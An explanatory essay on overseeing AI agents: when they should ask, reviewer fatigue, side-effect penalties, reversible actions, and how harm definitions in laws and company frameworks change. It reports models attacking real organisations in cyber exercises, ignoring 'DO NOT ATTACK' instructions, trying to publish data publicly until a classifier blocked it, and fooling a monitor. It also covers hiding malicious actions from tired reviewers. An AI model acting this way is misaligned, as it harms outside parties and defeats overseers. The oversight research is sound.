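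An agent can avoid some questions by finding the answer itself. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) limits how often agents can interrupt and penalizes low-value questions. An agent that is unsure whether a database is live should look that up before asking. If it still can't tell and nobody is available, it can stop. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) reports that letting agents quit risky or ambiguous tasks made them substantially safer and only slightly less helpful.

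### How frequent questions wear reviewers out

The rule treats r as fixed, but r falls as the system asks more questions. According to Anthropic, users of Claude Code approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Most of those prompts probably concern safe commands, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. The company's comparison of auto mode with paid testers provides stronger evidence. The testers blocked about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than real users.

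With the same $100,000 loss and $2 cost, the threshold for asking changes as follows:

| Chance that the reviewer catches the harm | Ask when p is above |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 25,000 |
| 17% | 1 in 8,500 |
| 5% | 1 in 2,500 |

An action with a one-in-5,000 chance of harm is worth asking about at the start of the session but not after 50 prompts, because the reviewer has become less useful by then, even though the action is just as dangerous. Each unnecessary question takes time to answer and makes the reviewer less likely to catch the next real problem.

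*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated this effect on 125 actions by a coding agent, many of them deliberately hard to judge. The simulated reviewer is perfectly reliable for the first 25 reviews, then its reliability falls by 2 percentage points with each further review until it reaches 20 percent. When every action went to this reviewer, 57 percent of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42 percent when only 64 percent of all actions were sent. Turan assumed the fatigue curve instead of measuring it, so the simulation shows how too much review could backfire but not how many questions are too many.

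An attacker can exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, a guard that sent 88 percent of routine actions for review let the malicious action through 40 percent of the time after 50 harmless ones. A guard that sent only 26 percent for review stopped it every time after the same number of harmless actions.

Approvals from tired reviewers can also corrupt the system's definition of harm. If developers treat each approval as a label meaning "acceptable", a reviewer who clicks through a newly forbidden action teaches the system that the action is still allowed. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and delivery pressure, and that tools shouldn't treat them as a lasting preference.

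### Questions that people can answer

People catch more when the questions are few and clear. In Yan's study, each participant supervised 18 actions described in plain language, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Participants who had to review each action individually blocked 59.6 percent of those seven. Dangerous commands were much rarer in Anthropic's comparison, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

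Another group in Yan's study first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They received fewer prompts, 10.9 on average instead of 18, but blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved more of what the assistant asked about:

| Action beyond the task | Approved, asked about every action | Approved, own rules |
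|---|---|---|
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 59% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 48% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 74% |

The second column covers only people whose rule was "ask", so it leaves out those who had already chosen "never". That explains some of the difference in approvals but not the weaker blocking overall, so showing fewer prompts does not necessarily make them better.

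The content of the prompt matters too. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that a bare "Allow this action?" leaves the user essentially guessing. Even the full command may not be enough. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) points out that someone who approves "python3 setup.py" also approves whatever the script contains. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) adds that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action itself. For a deletion, a good prompt would state which system holds the data, who uses it and whether a backup exists.

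Users may pay more attention when asked about a whole plan than when asked about a single command. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. But they may often reject a plan because they dislike the approach, not because it is dangerous. An approved plan can also include a harmful command nobody foresaw. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves.

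### Penalising what can't be undone

Researchers have also tried to make agents cautious without giving them a list of harms. One early method is relative reachability, from *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018). It penalises an agent for making situations harder to reach than they would have been if it had done nothing. A situation the agent needs N steps to reach has a reachability of γ^N, where γ is a number just below 1, and a situation it can never reach has a reachability of 0. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all possible situations.

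For example, let γ = 0.9 and consider the reachability of the situation in which a certain file exists. If the agent does nothing, the file still exists and the reachability is 1. If the agent deletes the file but can restore it from a backup in three steps, the reachability is 0.9³ ≈ 0.73, a loss of 0.27. Without a backup, the loss is 1. The method therefore discourages permanent deletion more strongly, even though nobody has told the agent that the file matters.

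Attainable utility preservation asks instead how an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) argues that an agent that can still pursue many different goals can often still pursue the correct one, even if its designers haven't identified it yet. For each of several extra goals i, let Q_i(a) be how well the agent could do on that goal after action a. In one common version, the agent maximises

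task reward − λ · Σ |Q_i(a) − Q_i(nothing)| / Σ Q_i(nothing),

where λ sets how cautious it is.

Suppose doing nothing gives values of 5, 5 and 5 on three extra goals, and permanently deleting a file changes them to 2, 5 and 6. The changes add up to 4, and dividing by 15 gives 0.27. With λ = 5, the penalty is 1.33, so a task reward of 1 doesn't justify the deletion. If a backup keeps the values at 4.8, 5 and 5.2, the penalty is 0.13 and the agent can go ahead. Increases count as well as decreases, which discourages an agent from acquiring powers it doesn't need.

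According to *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the method produced cautious but effective behaviour even when the extra goals were random. The tests used small grid worlds, where it is easy to compute what the agent could still achieve. Nobody can compute this exactly for an agent with a web browser. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces those values with other scoring functions and adjusts λ during use, with a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. But somebody then has to identify the undesirable outcomes, which again requires a current definition of harm.

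Robots can combine the two safeguards. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) trained simulated robots to detect and avoid states they couldn't recover from, such as having pushed an object off a table, and to ask for help if they entered one anyway. Asking afterward is enough if someone only needs to put the object back, but it is too late if the object has broken.

### Backups, staged changes and dry runs

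Developers can often make an action reversible without calculating a penalty. They can keep backups, hold deleted data for a few days before erasing it, or have the agent do a dry run, which lists what a command would change without changing it. People can then check the list or the held data against a new definition of harm before the damage becomes permanent.

These precautions are often missing. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of problems with coding agents' access to files. Among the cases where it was clear whether recovery was possible, 40 percent were at least partly unrecoverable and another 29 percent took substantial effort to repair. People are probably more likely to report severe losses, so such losses may make up a smaller share of all mistakes.

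The same researchers built a file system, YoloFS, that holds an agent's changes apart from the real files until the user accepts them. It also takes a snapshot after each command, so the agent can inspect what the command did and undo it. Agents noticed and undid the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part of its task, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it, and interrupted the user less.

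Reversibility also changes when it is worth asking. If restoring a deleted database costs $500 instead of $100,000, the threshold for a $2 question rises from one in 25,000 to one in 125, which leaves the reviewer more attention for irreversible actions. But if the restore fails 5 percent of the time, the expected loss is 0.95 · 500 + 0.05 · 100,000 = $5,475, and the threshold falls to about one in 1,400. So an untested backup doesn't justify asking many fewer questions.

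A backup also has to be somewhere the agent can't delete it. PocketOS lost its volume-level backups along with its live data, and an agent can delete the folder where the version-control program Git keeps a project's history. Someone must also notice the harm in time. A 48-hour recovery period helps when customers complain the same day, but it would have expired long before Anthropic found the false murder tip that its model had sent 72 days earlier.

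### Harms that an undo button misses

An agent can leak data without changing any files. Zhong and colleagues found that leaked secrets made up 17 percent of the harmful operations in their reports. Restoring a snapshot cannot undo a leak because, as they put it, "a leaked credential cannot be unread". The owner can replace a leaked password, but not a patient's medical history. YoloFS therefore asks before an agent reads sensitive files, but lets most changes go ahead for later review.

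Publishing has the same problem. In one case inside Anthropic, a report failed to upload to an internal drive, and Claude tried to put it on a public code-sharing site instead. The auto-mode classifier blocked it. If the report had been published, Claude could have taken it down but could not have deleted any copies that readers had made. Deleting a public insult also doesn't undo the hurt to the person who read it.

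Relative reachability could in principle detect both harms if its description of the world included who had read what. If that description includes only the website's contents, deleting the post looks like a complete repair.

An action can also do harm before anyone reverses it. A driverless car that stops in front of a fire engine can drive off a few minutes later, but it has already delayed the fire crew. Doing nothing isn't a safe baseline for such a car either, because staying where it is causes the harm.

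Strict reversibility also prevents useful work. An agent that may take only reversible actions can't submit a tax return, send a condolence letter or destroy records that a company is legally required to erase. A penalty on increases in ability can also stop it from installing a tool it needs for its task. Delays help with some of these actions, since a message held for ten minutes can still be cancelled. For the rest, the operator has to accept some risk or ask a person, and it makes most sense to save the reviewer's attention for these questions.

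## Who keeps the definition current, and how does a change reach deployed systems?

Legislators, regulators and AI developers each maintain some definitions of unacceptable harm, and they revise them often. They usually have to publish their revisions, but few rules require anyone to retest models already in use.

### Official thresholds

The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), known as SB 53, regulates developers of frontier models, which are models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm has to come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

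- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, originally used the term "critical harm" and set the threshold at 100 or more people or at least $1 billion. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. The Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) adopts California's definition. According to the law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026 and they take effect on 1 January 2027.

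The amendment adds some events to the definition and removes others. A single attack that seriously injures 60 people is below the original threshold but above the new one. The original bill didn't require a single incident, so ten separate attacks that each injured 12 people could have added up to a critical harm, but none of them is large enough under the amended act.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) takes its definition of systemic risk from the EU's AI Act, which sets no numbers for it. The risk must be specific to the most advanced general-purpose models, affect the EU market significantly and be able to spread at scale. Developers who sign the code must always assess four such risks: weapons of the kinds listed above, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They also write their own criteria for deciding whether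 a risk is acceptable.

Developers have definitions too. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which describes the dangerous capabilities the company tests for, uses a much higher threshold than either state.

| Definition | Deaths or serious injuries | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, catastrophic risk | More than 50 | More than $1 billion |
| Original RAISE bill, critical harm | 100 or more | At least $1 billion |
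| Amended RAISE Act, catastrophic risk | More than 50 | More than $1 billion |
| EU code, systemic risk | No figure | No figure |
| OpenAI, severe harm | Thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars |

These thresholds are far too high to guide an agent's everyday decisions. An agent trained to avoid only the harms that SB 53 defines as catastrophic could still delete the live database of every small company it worked for. The break-ins during Anthropic's cybersecurity exercises also fell far below the thresholds. A separate reporting rule in the EU code fits such cases better. It gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that their model was involved, however few people the breach harmed.

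### Who has to act when the wording changes

From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". This required review doesn't include the definition of "catastrophic risk". New York's new oversight office may recommend changes to any part of the state's act in its annual reports, which begin in 2028. DWT notes that the regulator can also write its own rules, a broad power that California's law doesn't give its agency.

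Both states require large developers to publish a safety framework and review it at least once a year. If a developer makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published policies of this kind. The EU code also calls for a version number, a date and a log of what changed and why.

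A framework change alone doesn't trigger a test of deployed models in either state. The EU code comes closer to requiring one. A developer must redo its risk assessment of a model if it has reasonable grounds to think its earlier justification no longer holds, for example after a serious incident. It must also update its report on each of its most capable models every six months, unless that model's capabilities and behaviour haven't changed.

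That exemption makes sense while the definition stays fixed. If the definition changes, an unchanged model can become unacceptable. The general duty might still cover this case, since it applies whenever new developments suggest that an assessment is materially inaccurate, but the developer has to notice the change.

An outdated assessment can also affect newer models. The code lets developers treat a model released before the code's publication as a safe reference, provided they know enough about it and have no other reason to consider its risks unacceptable. A new model that seems no more dangerous than the reference then needs less scrutiny. If the reference model was never tested for a newly recognised harm, the models compared with it may go untested for that harm too.

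### One developer drops persuasion, another adds manipulation

OpenAI narrowed its definition on 15 April 2025. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that the company would no longer specifically evaluate how persuasive its models were, although recent models had already reached "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously said it wouldn't release any model above medium risk.

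Under the new version, OpenAI tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. It also studies five research categories that it doesn't yet track. Persuasion is in neither group. To be tracked, a risk must now meet five criteria, including that the harm is immediate or can't be remedied. A campaign that shifts opinions over several months might not meet that criterion.

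Some experts praised the clearer categories. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, an essay by the blogger thezvi, argued that persuasion should at least have remained a research category and warned that OpenAI's change log was incomplete.

OpenAI didn't need to retest models that had passed the persuasion test, because removing a category can't turn a pass into a failure. But without the test, OpenAI could miss a later model's rise from medium to high persuasion risk. The EU code, published three months later, made harmful manipulation one of its four compulsory risks. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, explaining how its practices fit the EU code and California's law. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation. One model can therefore fall under two definitions of severe risk at once.

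Google DeepMind widened its definition on 22 September 2025 by adding harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The term covers capabilities that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations. A company representative told Axios that it had developed new tests, including studies with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Retesting matters more after a change like this, because a model could have passed every earlier test without being tested for manipulation. It isn't clear whether Google DeepMind ran the new tests on models it had already released.

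Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) on 17 April, the fourth version in 23 months. It added a new kind of threshold, Tracked Capability Levels, in some areas. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, considers this an improvement but finds that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement, with little outside accountability.

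OpenAI's framework already had a "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, but it didn't specify the safeguards such a model would need. It said only that OpenAI should halt further development until it had specified them. The gap became urgent in 2026:

- On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might meet the threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported the same day that the company was rewriting the framework.
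- On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the threshold.
- On 18 November, OpenAI published safeguards for research, internal use and outside use. They include training without an internet connection and a mechanism to stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

In this case, OpenAI had to complete an old rule because of a new model. It is unclear from the announcements whether OpenAI also reassessed models that people were already using.

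### What Anthropic asked of its testing partners

A definition can also reach an agent through its instructions, without retraining. In August 2026, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to commit to a set of practices. Most of them correspond to something that had gone wrong in the exercises where Claude models attacked real organisations:

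| Practice | What had gone wrong |
|---|---|
| State which targets, actions and networks are in and out of scope | Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with almost the same name as the fictional target |
| Phrase limits as instructions, not as claims about the environment | The models had been told they had no internet access, which was false |
| Verify before every evaluation that the test environment is isolated | A configuration error had left the connection open |
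| Confirm that the task can be solved | Two models lost their practice targets and went on to attack others |
| Give the monitor the scope of the exercise | One monitor accepted the agent's claim that the setting was simulated |

The wording of a limit matters because a claim such as "You do not have internet access" can be false, as it was in these exercises. "You should not access the internet" prohibits using the connection whether or not it is real, so the model doesn't have to decide that first.

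Partners first check the isolation by having the model look for weaknesses in the test environment and try to escape. They do this under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sealed environment. If the model escapes, it should stop and report the escape. During the evaluation itself, the monitor watches the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic.

Instructions alone aren't enough, since Mythos 5 sometimes kept attacking even when its instructions had the heading "DO NOT ATTACK". The practices cover only cybersecurity tests, not customers' everyday work.

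Anthropic had already used a stricter process for its own training environments. During the month-long freeze in April 2026, it required environments and rewards to follow an agreed specification. Each environment's owners had to fix any faults, and every repaired environment had to be recertified before Anthropic could use it in another training run. This protects future models, but a model that has already learned from a faulty environment keeps those lessons until someone retrains it or restricts what it can do.

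### A procedure for changing a definition

The procedure below combines these practices with the tests described in earlier sections. None of these organisations has published it.

1. Give each version of the definition a number, a date and an owner, and record which version each harm predictor learned from.
2. Apply the old and new versions to stored cases, and list the cases whose verdict flips.
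3. Run those cases as matched pairs on every harm predictor, once under each version.
4. Retrain any predictor that fails, and restrict the system until it passes.
5. Record who approved the change, the test results and the errors that remain.

Suppose a company's agents send spreadsheets to outside contractors. Version 4 of the company's rule prohibits sending payment details and price lists. Version 5 prohibits sending payment details and customers' home addresses, but allows price lists.

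The company has records of 200,000 attempted uploads, including what each file contained, so a program can apply both versions of the definition without anyone rereading the files. The program finds 2,400 uploads that are newly forbidden and 600 that are newly allowed, together 1.5 percent of the total. The company sets aside 300 newly forbidden and 100 newly allowed uploads for testing and keeps the rest for retraining.

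One of the company's two harm predictors is a classifier that was trained on version 4 and never receives the rule as input. The other is a monitor that receives the current rule with each upload. A pair counts as correct only if the predictor gives the right answer under both versions, and the company requires 95 percent of pairs to be correct for each kind of flip.

| Predictor | Newly forbidden | Newly allowed | Decision |
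|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, before retraining | 0 of 300 | 0 of 100 | Retrain |
| Monitor | 231 of 300 (77%) | 96 of 100 (96%) | Restrict, then improve |
| Classifier, after retraining | 288 of 300 (96%) | 95 of 100 (95%) | Accept |

The original classifier gets every pair wrong because it gives the same verdict under both versions. After retraining, the old classifier handles the version 4 half of each pair and the new one handles the version 5 half. The company also tests 1,000 uploads whose verdict didn't change, to check whether retraining broke anything that used to work.

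Retraining takes ten days. The agents attempt 4,000 uploads a week, of which about 48 are newly forbidden, so they would attempt roughly 69 of these before the new classifier is ready. The old classifier would let all of them through. The monitor would catch about 53 and miss 16.

The company therefore restricts uploads on the day the rule changes. A simple program holds every spreadsheet that seems to contain addresses until a person has checked it. If it holds 5 percent of uploads, reviewers check 200 a week, which takes just under seven hours at two minutes each.

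Even the retrained classifier misses 4 percent of the newly forbidden uploads, or about two a week. With only 300 test cases, the true figure could plausibly be between one and three a week. Someone has to decide whether to accept that or continue the extra human checks. The record should name that person, so that nobody later mistakes a 95 percent pass mark for a guarantee.

### Slow rules and interested owners

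Written definitions often lag behind events. New York state senators introduced the RAISE bill in March 2025, and the amended act takes effect 21 months later. In the meantime, Google DeepMind published two new versions of its framework and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

A broad definition such as "systemic risk" can cover a new harm without an amendment, but two developers may interpret it differently, and no program could apply it to 200,000 stored uploads. A numerical threshold is easier to apply but slower to change. An organisation can use a broad principle to decide whether a new harm counts, then write a precise, testable rule. If the harm is already happening, the organisation can impose a temporary restriction before doing either.

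The owners of a definition also have interests in its wording. AiNews reports that OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements if rivals release high-risk systems without comparable safeguards. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but the company disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

Legislation is also open to pressure. City & State New York (2025) describes Hochul's proposed amendments as a complete rewrite of the RAISE Act, which legislators considered a significant weakening and strengthened before she signed. The amended act replaced the original bill's ban on deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm with publication and reporting requirements. It also cut the maximum penalty for repeat violations from $30 million to $3 million, although it made the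 casualty threshold stricter by lowering it from 100 people to just over 50.

Revisions sometimes make the threshold stricter for developers. According to a California State Assembly committee's analysis, an earlier draft of SB 53 set the threshold at more than 100 people, and the final version lowered it to more than 50.

Publishing each change makes a self-interested edit easier to spot but doesn't undo it. Critics noticed at once that OpenAI had dropped persuasion, and OpenAI went ahead anyway. Separating responsibilities may help more. Under the EU code, a developer can help show that it has allocated responsibility properly by assigning the monitoring of its risk processes to a senior manager who isn't also in charge of research or products. In the spreadsheet example, the person who approves the two expected misses a week shouldn't be the manager who wants faster uploads.

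The procedure can't begin until someone has recognised a harm through complaints, testers, audits or outside disclosures. Before OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests, comparing two versions of its rules couldn't have produced a list of flipped verdicts, because neither version would have mentioned emotional reliance.

After the definition changes, a company can shorten the delay that follows by checking old records against the new definition. The EU code requires developers to keep information about serious incidents for at least five years, but those records won't include a harm that nobody recognised at the time. Keeping every ordinary transcript would preserve more evidence but reduce users' privacy. A company that deletes its logs after 30 days can search only the last 30 days for a newly recognised harm.
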